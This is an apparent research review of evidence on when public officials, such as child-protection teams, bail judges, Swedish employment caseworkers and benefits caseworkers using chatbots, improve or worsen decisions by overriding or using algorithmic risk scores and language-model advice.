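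A recalculated score can be wrong about a child, so agreement with it doesn't prove that a worker made the right decision. The results of the investigations give some independent support for the workers' decisions. Among investigated calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers offered services in more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, and in only 15 percent of the rest. But the decision to offer services is another official's judgement, and it exists only for calls that somebody chose to investigate, so selective labels are a problem here too.

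The hotline results don't contradict the judges' poor record, because the two studies used different standards. The hotline workers often reached the answer the software would have given if its data had been correct. The judges had to improve on software whose data were already correct, which is much harder. A good record at spotting faulty scores is therefore weak evidence that the same staff should override scores based on correct data.

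### Being at risk and gaining from help

Both studies assume that a good risk ranking is a good guide to action. That is reasonable for bail because jail prevents nearly all misconduct before trial, so jailing the people most likely to misbehave prevents the most misconduct. It is less reasonable when officials are deciding whom to help, because a training course may do little for the person least likely to find work and a great deal for someone with better prospects.

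The following figures are invented. An employment office has 200 places on a training programme for 500 jobseekers, who are divided into five groups of 100. The office can predict perfectly how many people in each group will find work without training.

| Group | Find work without training | Find work with training | Additional jobs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long absence through illness | 10 | 12 | 2 |
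| No school certificate | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| Shop workers in a shrinking trade | 45 | 70 | 25 |
| Office workers returning after parental leave | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Nurses between jobs | 80 | 82 | 2 |

If the office gives the places to the two groups at highest risk, 7 more people find work. If it gives them to the shop workers and office workers, the increase is 40. The risk ranking contains no errors, but 33 fewer people find work if the office follows it.

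Suppose a caseworker moves 10 places from people without a certificate to shop workers. Her override adds two jobs, but an evaluator who checked only whether the places went to the people at highest risk would record 10 mistakes.

The office may still have good reasons to help the people with the worst prospects first. Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, a working paper on the Swedish Public Employment Service, describes the value of giving somebody a place as

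α(1 − y₀) + (1 − α)(y₁ − y₀)

where y₀ is the person's chance of finding work without the programme, y₁ is the chance with it, and α is the weight that the agency gives to need. At α = 1 only risk counts, and at α = 0 only the gain from the programme counts. In the example, an office that gives the two equal weight would still choose the two groups at highest risk. If it gives need a weight of one quarter, it should choose the shop workers and the people who have been ill.

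Rambjer shows that when an agency cares about both, ranking people by risk guarantees the best allocation for any number of places only if the benefit steadily shrinks as people's own chances of finding work improve. In the example, the benefit doesn't follow this pattern, because the shop workers gain more than either group at higher risk. An official could therefore improve on a ranking based on perfect predictions of risk if she can tell who would gain.

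### Swedish caseworkers and the unemployed

Rambjer tested whether caseworkers' overrides improved decisions, using 130,705 decisions by 892 caseworkers about people who became unemployed in 2022. The Swedish employment agency's software estimates a jobseeker's chance of finding work within six months and recommends either independent job search or a programme, such as coaching or vocational training. Caseworkers see the recommendation but not the score. Jobseekers book a time for a remote meeting and the agency allocates the meetings among its caseworkers, so jobseekers are matched to caseworkers almost at random.

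Caseworkers departed from the advice in about 13.5 percent of cases, and overall they sent more people to programmes than the software recommended. Rambjer first measured how well caseworkers identified the people most in need, with the method Angelova and colleagues had used for judges. If a caseworker sends the neediest people to programmes, the people left to search alone have better prospects, so more of them should find work.

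By this measure, only 20 percent of caseworkers did better than the software. Among the people caseworkers left to search alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than if the software's ranking had selected the same number of people. The caseworkers still did slightly better than random selection, unlike most of the judges.

Caseworkers' overrides made decisions worse even though the advice they replaced was fairly weak. The software's predictions were correct 68 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for random guesses. The agency also applied cut-offs that changed with the length of unemployment, which removed about a third of the original ranking's benefit over a lottery.

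As the training example showed, caseworkers could look worse on this measure while helping more people into work. Rambjer therefore also compared jobseekers whose caseworkers often departed from the advice with those whose caseworkers seldom did. Compared with never departing from the advice, departing at the average rate was associated with a 1.4 percentage point lower share of jobseekers in full-time work within six months. After twelve months the estimated effect was about half as large and could have been due to chance, although earnings over the year were still about 3 percent lower.

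Someone on a course has less time to apply for jobs, so a short-term fall in employment doesn't prove that the course was useless. Rambjer found that the fall came mostly from which people the caseworkers chose for programmes, not from how many they chose. But she could follow employment reliably for only a year, and vocational training may take longer to help people find work. There is good evidence that overrides did harm in the short run, but much weaker evidence about their lasting effects.

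### Reasons for leaving someone to search alone

Swedish caseworkers who rejected a recommendation of job-search assistance had to record why. Rambjer compared the share of jobseekers in these cases who found work within six months with the 55.6 percent she would expect if jobseekers were chosen at random to search alone.

| Reason for leaving the person to search alone | Jobseekers | Employment rate compared with random selection |
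| --- | --- | --- |
| Already worked a little or would soon start a job | 1,164 | 23.5 points higher |
| Had good prospects, in the caseworker's opinion | 502 | 6.8 points higher |
| Already had help from a body funded by employers and unions | 295 | 16.5 points lower |
| Sat on a company's board and was therefore ineligible | 448 | 17.5 points lower |
| Declined to take part | 195 | 32.0 points lower |

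If a caseworker learns that someone will start a job next month, the software's estimate is out of date. Caseworkers' own opinions about a person's prospects were also useful, though much less so than facts like this. The comparison is rough because most people who received this recommendation had been unemployed for at least six months, so they weren't typical jobseekers.

The people in the last three rows may or may not have benefited from the programme, but their low employment rates show that caseworkers often overrode the software for reasons other than a prediction. When somebody sat on a company's board, the caseworker was applying an eligibility rule. When somebody declined to take part, the caseworker could have insisted and referred a continued refusal for a possible sanction, but she accepted the refusal. An agency that counted all these cases as prediction errors would misunderstand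 why its staff overrode the software.

Caseworkers also changed who got places on programmes. The software recommended programmes to 16.1 percent of immigrants and 6.6 percent of people born in Sweden, a gap that Rambjer considers much larger than the difference in their prospects justified. Caseworkers narrowed the gap by sending 15.3 percent of immigrants and 12.7 percent of Swedish-born people. But more frequent departures from the recommendations were associated with lower employment among Swedish-born jobseekers and had no clear effect on immigrants, so more equal access may not have helped either group.

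### When an override uses up a scarce place

In many services, an override for one person also affects whoever comes next. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) studies this in homelessness services. A rule there may give priority to the most vulnerable household even though a less vulnerable one would benefit more from a place in transitional housing.

In their mathematical model, a caseworker has a limited number of overrides. She should use one only if the gain exceeds what she could expect from saving it. Suppose she has one override left and two decisions to make. In half of all decisions an override would achieve nothing, and in the other half it would add 10 months of stable housing on average. Saving the override for the second decision would therefore add 5 months on average. If overriding today would add only 3 months, she should wait, even though the household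 in front of her would benefit.

How long an official should wait to use an override depends on how much the gains from overriding vary. If a few overrides prevent disasters and most achieve little, she should save them for the rare serious cases. If the gains are fairly similar, she is unlikely to find a much better use by waiting.

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records from St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when people had recently moved out of it. They also overrode more on Mondays and early in the financial year, though staffing and intake schedules could explain that. The comparison suggests that a low override rate may reflect full housing rather than trust in the rule, but it doesn't show whether the overrides improved anyone's life. The researchers also had to reconstruct the standing rule from past decisions.

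### When an override is likely to help

An official is most likely to improve a decision when she knows a specific, checkable fact that the software lacks or has wrong. Examples are the true case history on the hotline worker's other screen and the Swedish jobseeker's new job. She is much less likely to help by giving more weight to something the software has already counted. If a fraud model includes earlier repayment orders, a clerk who raises her estimate because of one is counting it twice.

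Information that the software doesn't use can also mislead officials, as the weaker judges' reaction to missing telephone numbers shows. Before letting officials use such a fact to justify overrides, an agency could check whether it predicts the outcome in past cases. The agency could then add the reliable predictors to the form that feeds the software.

Overriding a sound risk score can also be right when the agency aims to help people and the score measures only their risk. But the official then needs to know who would benefit, and the Swedish results suggest that meeting someone and asking questions isn't enough to tell. Caseworkers seldom learn what would have happened to the same person without the programme, so they have little opportunity to improve their judgment. A trial that randomly allocated places among borderline applicants would give caseworkers and software designers better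 evidence.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, but that figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for caseworkers. The judges usually decided without speaking to the defendant, from a report that contained nearly everything they knew. The law gave them a single aim, and the software predicted whether it would be met. Caseworkers often know more about the person and have to balance several aims. That gives them more room to improve on the advice, but it also makes their mistakes harder to detect. An evaluator can count missed court dates, but it is much harder to tell whether a caseworker was right to leave a child with a struggling family.

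The variation among officials is more likely to carry over to other settings. In both the American court and the Swedish employment service, a minority did better than the software while the average official did worse. The average alone would therefore be a poor basis for banning overrides or leaving them unrestricted. A ban would also have prevented the hotline workers from correcting for the false zeros, which the county discovered only after it started using the software.

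## What happens to the people affected

Most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm got worse results than the algorithm would have, but they might have done even worse without it. Suppose a judge decides 70 percent of cases correctly by herself and 75 percent when she can see a risk score, while the score alone would be right 80 percent of the time. The score improves her decisions, even though she would be right more often if she never overrode it. A court deciding whether to introduce the score should consider the improvement from 70 to 75 percent. The gap between 75 and 80 percent matters only if the court could legally let the software decide.

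Grimon and Mills's child-protection trial measured the first difference, using outcomes that matter to the families themselves.

### A score for some of 4,681 children

The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five social workers discussed new reports of possible abuse or neglect. For each report, a team read the caller's account aloud, looked up the family's records and decided together whether to send an investigator. The teams sent one in about 30 percent of cases.

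For randomly chosen households, the team could also see a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. That chance was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20. The score came from a model trained on about 500,000 earlier records and depended mostly on the family's history with child protection. The model did not use race or anything in the new report. A child with no history could therefore get a low score even if the caller clearly described sexual abuse, which state law required the agency to investigate.

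Managers encouraged the teams to look at the score but did not require it, and the score came with no recommendation. Teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see it. Households that were reported again kept their original assignment, so families in the comparison group went without a score for the whole trial.

Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state. This avoids much of the selective-labels problem, because hospitals record a child's injuries whether or not the agency investigated the family. The researchers also built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, including injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs.

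### Fewer injuries without more investigations

When teams could see the score, hospital visits for injuries fell by 21 percent, from about 17 to 13 for every 100 children. The harm index fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = .046). Yet the teams did not investigate more children overall, or investigate high-scoring children more often.

The most likely explanation is that the teams chose different children to visit. Suppose each team is assigned 100 children, 10 of whom will be injured unless somebody visits, and can visit 30. If one team visits 3 of the 10 children in danger and the other visits 5, then 7 unvisited children are injured in the first group and 5 in the second. Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so less harm among unvisited children suggests that the team left safer children unvisited.

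The trial showed this pattern. Among children whom the teams did not investigate, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower when the score was available, although this estimate is significant only at the 10 percent level. Investigators, who did not receive the score themselves, found injuries in about 11 percent of the children they visited in the group with scores, compared with 6 percent in the group without.

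Two further checks support the result. When a team tried to look up a score and found it temporarily unavailable, the children involved did no better than the comparison group. Less urgent hospital visits, which have little to do with maltreatment, also did not change.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than its direction. The 95 percent confidence interval for injuries runs from a fall of about 43 percent to a rise of about 2 percent. Grimon and Mills estimated the fall at 29 percent in the January 2025 version of their paper. The share of children with the most extreme levels of harm fell by 60 percent, but this represents only about 20 children, and the researchers had not planned the test in advance. Because such children had index values between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above average, those 20 may account for much of the improvement in the average.

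The score also had no significant effect on how often people reported the same children again, or on how many children the agency removed from home. The trial was too small to detect even a large change in removals. Reports are a poor measure of harm, because they depend on whether someone notices a child and decides to call.

### What the teams talked about

The teams' discussion notes give some clues about why their choices improved. Grimon and Mills used a computer to sort the notes into topics, then tested whether the topics could predict which teams had access to the score. The model did slightly better than guessing (0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the discussions had changed, but not by much.

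With the score available, the notes were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = .059) and 4.3 points more likely to contain words about time or urgency, such as "prior", "new" or "immediate" (p = .039). Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a long and disorganised history, so the team could focus more on what had changed. A family with a long file may gain little from another visit if an investigator came a few months ago, but a family whose circumstances have just worsened may need one urgently.

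Almost all of the reduction in harm came from difficult cases, where the notes contained question marks or words like "unclear", the team talked for at least 15 minutes, or the child had recently been in hospital. This fits the idea that the score freed the team to think about the hard parts of a decision.

The evidence about attention is only suggestive. The researchers chose their word lists to match the ways they thought the score might work, and the notes include only what someone typed, so they can miss other things people considered. The trial also can't show whether the number itself mattered or whether any reminder to consider the family's history would have worked as well. A third group of cases, with a reminder but no score, could have tested this.

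### Differences between groups of children

Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 percentage points more likely to be investigated than other children with similarly low risk. When teams could see the score, they investigated the two groups at similar rates. An investigation can be intrusive and frightening, so the change benefited the Black children if they were as safe as their scores suggested. Grimon and Mills detected no increase in harm among them, but there were too few children to rule one out.

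Only 170 children in the trial, less than 4 percent, were Black. Dividing them by risk and by access to the score left as few as 23 in a group. Across all Black children, investigations fell by an imprecisely estimated 13 percentage points.

In the comparison group, Hispanic children, girls and children from low-income families had more harm than other children, and Black children probably did too. Access to the score appeared to shrink these gaps by 50 to 80 percent, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how a statistical command handled their variables. The corrected estimates make it unlikely that the score widened the gaps by ethnicity, sex or income, as many critics of such tools had feared it would, but they do not establish that it narrowed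 them.

### The algorithm by itself

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills assumed that it would have selected the 30 percent of children with the highest scores for investigation. They used the comparison group, where teams had decided without any score, and filled in each child's outcome based on what the team had done and what the algorithm would have done.

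| The team's decision | The algorithm's decision | Harm if the algorithm had decided |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investigate | Investigate | As recorded |
| Do not investigate | Do not investigate | As recorded |
| Investigate | Do not investigate | As recorded, assuming the child would have been no worse off without the visit |
| Do not investigate | Investigate | Recorded harm minus an assumed benefit from a visit |

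The assumption in the third row favors the algorithm because it lets the algorithm cancel visits without harming anyone. For the fourth row, the researchers tried a range of benefits from a visit. As long as a visit reduced harm by less than one standard deviation, which they considered realistic, teams with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm alone, though the difference was well within what chance could produce. For children's health, the figures better support the claim that automation would be unlikely to do much better than people and the algorithm together. They give less support to the claim in the paper's summary that the combination would outperform automation.

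Estimating whom the algorithm would have investigated requires fewer assumptions. Acting alone, the algorithm would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than teams working without it did. Grimon and Mills found no sign that the extra investigations would have prevented more harm in those groups than teams that had the score did.

A compulsory investigation for very high scores, like the rule on Allegheny County's hotline, might have helped teams that could not see the score, but it would have added little once they could. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams did not investigate, harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could.

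### A similar tool in Douglas County

Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman ran a parallel trial in Douglas County, also in Colorado, with a tool from the same developers. According to Grimon and Mills, the three researchers found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but could not tell whether children were better off.

The pandemic disrupted that trial, and the trial's randomisation made effects on children harder to detect. The researchers chose at random, by team and day, which discussions would include a score, so a family without a score could get one if somebody reported it again. If half of the discussions included a score, a family with three reports would have a seven in eight chance of getting at least one score. Few such families would be left without a score for comparison.

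Douglas County let researchers record teams' discussions. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts covering 207 reports of maltreatment, some of which came with a score. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the software gave too much weight to old records and didn't take context into account. The researchers found only two instances of caseworkers changing a decision because of a high score, but they found no opposition to such tools on principle.

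These results contradict the larger trial less than they may seem to. In Grimon and Mills's county, too, teams did not investigate high-scoring children more often. A score can prompt somebody to ask who has custody, and the answer can affect the decision without anyone saying that the score changed their mind. But Eiermann and colleagues have good reason to expect modest effects in general, since a score that staff discount can't make much difference. Their recordings began soon after the tool was introduced, so teams may have learned to use it differently later.

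### A pretrial score in Wisconsin

Results from the courts are less encouraging. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes what the researchers believe was the first trial to randomise whether judges received a modern risk score. In Dane County, Wisconsin, court staff calculated a score for every arrested person but gave it to the judge only when the case number was even. The analysis covers 1,891 cases and, as Grimon and Mills point out, a single judge.

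The software rated a person's risk of missing court and risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flagged a raised risk of violent crime. A formula turned these ratings into a recommendation to demand cash bail or to release the person on a signed promise to return.

The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70 percent of cases without the score and 76 percent with it. But *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions. The judge released 705 people on a signature in each half of the trial. In the 2020 data, 211 of them committed a new crime when the judge had no score and 202 when the judge had one, a difference that chance could easily explain.

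A wrong decision can also mean demanding bail from someone who would have behaved well without it. Nobody can observe these mistakes directly, but randomisation lets researchers compare how often they occur. Suppose each half contains 1,000 people, of whom 700 would behave well if released on a signature. The judge releases 500 of the 700 in the half without the score and 520 in the half with it, so the judge demands unnecessary bail from 200 people in the first half and 180 in the second. Researchers don't know that the true number is 700, but they can still calculate the difference of 20 because that number should be about the same in both halves.

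Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following the recommendations alone would have led to worse decisions than the judge's, mainly because it would have meant more unnecessary cash bail, particularly for non-white people. A study in another American city found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, but it compared them at the same release rate. In Dane County, the software recommended cash bail for about 36 percent of people, while the judge demanded it from about 25 percent. The software could have ranked people's risks better than the judge and still made more mistakes because its threshold for recommending bail was set too low.

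Which of the two is better also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the evidence clearly favours the judge only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. Someone who gives missed dates more weight than that could reasonably remain undecided.

Imai and colleagues found some signs that the score made the judge more lenient with women and stricter with men whom the software rated as risky, but no substantial change in racial differences. All of these results are provisional because the 2024 analysis used only about 40 percent of the trial's cases. They fit the conclusion of *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

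### Racial disparities after a tool arrives

Two other studies compared child-protection decisions in Allegheny County before and after the county introduced a screening tool, one by Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince (2019) and one by Katherine Rittenhouse, Emily Putnam-Hornstein and Rhema Vaithianathan (2024). According to Grimon and Mills, both found smaller racial disparities in these decisions but less clear effects on children's welfare.

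The evaluation published by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2019) suggests why the effects on welfare are hard to judge. After the tool arrived, a larger share of the investigated children needed further action or were the subject of another report within 60 days, though this improvement partly faded. Decisions about children whom the county did not investigate may have become slightly less accurate, whereas in the Colorado trial those were the children who did better. The county also introduced new policies along with the tool, so the comparison can't show how much the tool contributed.

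A disparity can shrink without anyone being better off. Suppose an agency investigates 50 of 100 Black children and 30 of 100 white children. It could close the gap by investigating 20 more white children who are safe, or by no longer investigating 20 Black children who are in danger. Researchers therefore need to know what happened to the children as well as how many in each group were investigated. The Colorado trial had hospital records for this purpose, but it included too few Black children for a firm answer.

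Caseworkers may reduce disparities deliberately. Eiermann and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Cheng and colleagues, who interviewed caseworkers about how they used risk scores to address racial differences. Interviews can show what caseworkers were trying to do, but not how much they changed the disparities.

Some of this evidence also comes from people with an interest in the software. Vaithianathan led the development of the Colorado tool and co-wrote the 2024 study. Grimon and Mills's trial belongs to a research programme that Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein lead. Grimon and Mills registered their trial in advance and have openly corrected their errors, which makes their findings more credible. But a replication by researchers unconnected to the developers would be valuable.

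### Why the teams gained and the judges did not

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, reviews experiments on people working with AI. Grimon and Mills summarise it as finding that people and AI together are more likely to outperform the better of the two alone when the people have more expertise in the task and know where they have an advantage. The newer trials extend this research from test scores to outcomes for real children and defendants.

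The Colorado teams had just heard what the caller said about the child, while the software had data only on the family's past. Their training had used examples to explain this difference. The bail judges who did worse than their algorithm knew little beyond what was in the report they received. Grimon and Mills think that keeping the model's inputs narrow may have helped, because it made clear what staff were supposed to contribute. If they are right, adding more data to a model could improve its predictions and still make the final decisions worse.

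Group discussion is another possible reason. A social worker who misreads a score in a meeting has colleagues who can object, whereas a judge usually decides alone and within minutes. Grimon and Mills found that larger teams reduced some disparities more, but did not detect a greater reduction in overall harm. The agency also had not assigned team sizes at random.

The score also took seconds to read and recommended nothing, so a team could use it as one more fact about the family without having to accept or reject it. Some tools create more work. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who had to repair procedures that algorithms had disrupted and had little time to do it. It also describes a simple tool, built around caseworkers' own decisions, that led to better outcomes, but only after the agency had invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

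The Wisconsin trial suggests that extra information and a simple score are not enough. The judge in that trial had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from a lawyer about the person's job and family. The scores were also easy to read, although they came with a recommendation. Douglas County had all three features that might explain the Colorado results, but its trial could not show whether children benefited.

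Bail depends mainly on risk, which a score predicts, while a child-protection team also has to judge whether a visit would help. This is another difference between the two settings, and better software would not remove it.

Grimon and Mills varied only whether teams could see the score, so their trial cannot show which of these differences mattered. An agency could learn more by randomly assigning each report to a single worker or a team, and randomly choosing whether they see the score. If the score helped teams but not individuals, group discussion would be the most likely explanation. The agency could test the other explanations in the same way, for example by adding a recommendation to the score for some reports.

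## When the advice is text from a language model

In the Colorado child-protection trial, teams usually wrote the score in their notes, so Grimon and Mills knew what advice the teams had seen. This is much harder to know when the advice comes from a language model, software that generates text in response to a question or instruction. A caseworker may ask a chatbot about a benefit rule, read the answer and tell the client something slightly different, without anyone else learning that she asked.

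Language models can also summarise a long file or write the first draft of a document. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026) describes a tool that searches an organisation's databases and fills in a benefit application while the caseworker meets the client. The caseworker can correct the entries and must approve the form.

### How text differs from a score

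A fraud model gives an applicant the same score whichever clerk opens the file, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the clerk asks and can vary even between nearly identical questions. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a client who receives a cash gift from a relative. Chatbots built on GPT models usually answer correctly that the gift counts as income, but sometimes answer that the client doesn't need to report it.

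Errors are also harder to spot in fluent text than in a score. A score of 8 that should be a 5 is wrong as a whole, but a paragraph about a rule can contain four correct statements and one wrong one in the same confident prose. A clerk who knows the first four are right has some reason to believe the fifth.

A summary also affects which facts an official sees. The Home Office has tested a tool that summarises transcripts of British asylum interviews. These can run to 50 pages or more, according to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). An official can't notice that a summary leaves out a threat or an arrest unless she reads the transcript, and the tool is meant to reduce that reading. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a policy paper by a campaign group, argues that such omissions could change the outcome of a case in ways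 nobody can see or predict. According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a website on immigration law, the department's tools create new text for the official to consider instead of just indexing existing information.

A language model may miss what an experienced official would look for. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, used a language model to search a Canadian child-welfare agency's case notes for progress towards each family's agreed goals. The model could help caseworkers find gaps in their work. But it missed developments that took social-work training to recognise, which is where caseworkers would have most wanted help. The study did not test how caseworkers responded to the model.

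### Staff who start before their agency does

Officials can use a chatbot in a web browser without their agency having to buy and install it, as it would a scoring system. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025. Sixty-eight percent had used generative AI (software such as ChatGPT that creates text or images) at work. In the seven EU countries, 65 percent had used it, but only 19 percent said their organisation had adopted any AI. In Britain, 55 percent had used it and 36 percent said their organisation had adopted AI.

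These percentages probably overstate use among public employees. Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and may be unusually comfortable with technology. A third worked in education. In social welfare and housing, the category closest to a benefits office, 49 percent had used generative AI. Most use was also only loosely related to decisions about individuals. More than 70 percent of users wrote emails with generative AI, while direct work with the public was among the least common uses in every profession.

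The gap between staff and agencies still matters for research. If officials use their own accounts on public chatbots, the agency has no record of the questions or the answers. Officials may also not know the rules. Only 8 percent of British respondents had heard of the government's framework for generative AI, published a year earlier. Even when an agency provides an official tool, staff may not use it. At the US General Services Administration, 35 percent of employees tried the internal chatbot in its first five weeks, according to GSA's own evaluation.

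### A correct rule with a wrong exception

A simplified example based on SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, shows why nobody can calculate a meaningful override rate for text. A 67-year-old client in California has medical bills of $100 a month and spends $20 on bus fares to appointments. She can deduct both from her income, which may increase her benefit. Her caseworker asks a chatbot, which correctly answers that clients over 60 can deduct medical expenses but wrongly excludes the cost of travel.

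Suppose 100 caseworkers receive this answer. Sixty follow it completely, 25 keep the rule but deduct the fares anyway, and 15 ignore the answer and find the right one in the manual. If any departure from the answer counts as an override, the override rate is 40 percent. If only ignoring the whole answer counts, it is 15 percent. If the researcher counts the rule and the exception separately, caseworkers depart from 40 of 200 statements, or 20 percent. A caseworker could also rephrase her question, get a correct answer and follow it. The researcher would then have to decide which answer was the recommendation.

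It is more useful to compare these caseworkers with 100 similar ones who have no chatbot. The figures are again invented.

| What the caseworker deducts | No chatbot | Chatbot's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bills and fares (correct) | 70 | 40 |
| Bills only | 10 | 60 |
| Nothing | 20 | 0 |
| Total deductions missed each month | $2,600 | $1,200 |

The language model's answer leads more caseworkers to get the case wrong, but it also cuts the deductions that clients miss by more than half. This is because clients gain more from the correct rule in the answer than they lose from the incorrect exception. An override rate would not measure either effect.

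Researchers can measure several things in its place:

- They can compare accuracy with and without help, both for the whole case and for each part of it, and weight mistakes by what they cost the client.
- They can count errors carried over from the advice into the final decision. In the example, 60 caseworkers leave out the fares with the chatbot, compared with 30 without it, so the advice accounts for a rise of 30 percentage points.
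- They can record whether a caseworker opens the rule that the chatbot cites before she answers the client. If the source contradicts the answer, researchers can then see whether those who opened it made fewer mistakes.
- They can compare the draft with the version the caseworker sends. Someone who knows the rules then has to separate corrections from changes of style, since a caseworker might delete the wrong exception just to shorten the letter.

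With these measures, researchers can detect the effect of a fact missing from a summary only if they know what the full file contains. They could take summaries of closed cases, remove an important fact from some of them, and compare the decisions officials make with and without it. To study chatbots and drafts in live work, an agency would need to keep each question, the exact answer, the sources and the final text.

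### Caseworkers with good and bad suggestions

Gosciak and colleagues ran the most informative experiment so far. Between May and July 2025, they recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but don't decide who gets them. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. The questions were based on mistakes common in real cases.

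The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help and 94 to see a chatbot suggestion beside every question. They had prepared the suggestions in advance, so they could decide how many were wrong. Benefits experts helped choose the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible wrong one.

| Share of suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers | Average share of questions answered correctly |
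| --- | --- | --- |
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76% |

Even fairly poor suggestions helped on average, because the questions were hard and caseworkers got only half of them right on their own. But caseworkers improved little when the suggestions' accuracy rose above about 90 percent. Those in the last group would have scored at least 96 percent if they had followed every suggestion. Gosciak and colleagues call this leveling off the "AI underreliance plateau".

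The researchers measured the effect of wrong suggestions using the 35 questions for which some caseworkers had seen one. Without help, caseworkers answered 38 percent of these correctly. A correct suggestion raised this to 73 percent, and a wrong one lowered it by 18 points to about 20 percent. On easy questions, which at least three-quarters of unaided caseworkers got right, a wrong suggestion reduced accuracy by about two-thirds.

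A chatbot therefore has to be more reliable on easy questions to be worth using. A correct suggestion can add at most 25 points on these questions, while a wrong one subtracts about 50, so suggestions would have to be right at least two-thirds of the time for the gains to offset the losses. Only four of the 35 questions were easy, however, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

Caseworkers' opinions of a chatbot's accuracy were almost uncorrelated with its real accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often. So the same people relied too much on wrong suggestions and too little on correct ones.

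Gosciak and colleagues consider the unused correct suggestions to be the much larger problem. Their figures support this for a chatbot that is right 85 percent of the time, as a real one was on the study's questions. In 100 questions like the 35, caseworkers would still get about 23 wrong despite a correct suggestion (27 percent of 85), while wrong suggestions would cause about 3 additional mistakes (18 percent of 15). The two kinds of mistake have different moral weight, though, because the 23 are missed opportunities to help, while the other 3 clients would have received better information without the chatbot.

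The suggestions didn't save time either. The typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without, although caseworkers didn't have to write questions to the chatbot and had no sources to check. In the middle of the survey, 37 percent of them failed a demanding attention test, so some of the unused suggestions may reflect careless reading instead of distrust. Real questions rarely come with a list of answers, and the real chatbot's accuracy fell to 76 percent when it had to answer in free text.

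That chatbot came from Nava, a company that builds software for public services. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, reports on a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in six organisations. About 65 percent used the chatbot, submitting an average of 14 questions each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The report's headline claim is that the chatbot improves accuracy by an average of 40 percent. This is probably the gain from the experiment, where accuracy rose by 21 points from 49 percent. More than half of the caseworkers who received suggestions in the experiment saw almost perfect ones, so the figure does not estimate how much the chatbot improved accuracy in the pilot.

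### Time saved and decisions improved

Most trials inside governments have focused on time. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* gave 20,000 employees an assistant that works inside programs such as Word and Outlook. The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) and the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) each tested the same assistant in one department. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Ireland's central bank. Participants in all of these trials, and in the Home Office's trial, reported their own time use.

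| Trial | Staff and task | Self-reported time | Evidence on quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home Office, interview summaries | Up to 60 asylum officials with the tool and 15 without; 429 cases | 23 minutes less per case | Reviewers approved a similar share of sampled decisions |
| Home Office, policy search | 50 asylum officials with the tool and 30 without; 484 cases | 37 minutes less per case | Reviewers approved a similar share of sampled decisions |
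| Department for Work and Pensions | Survey of 1,716 users and 2,535 non-users; office tasks | 19 minutes less per day | Users rated their own work 0.49 points higher on a 7-point scale |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 licences, with diaries from about a third of users; office tasks | Small savings on most tasks | Users reported invented content and checked outputs inconsistently |
| Fitzpatrick and colleagues | 143 central bank staff; questions about insurers' reports or data | Reports: 33 minutes instead of 50. Data: no clear difference | Graders scored answers 17% higher for reports and 12% lower for data |

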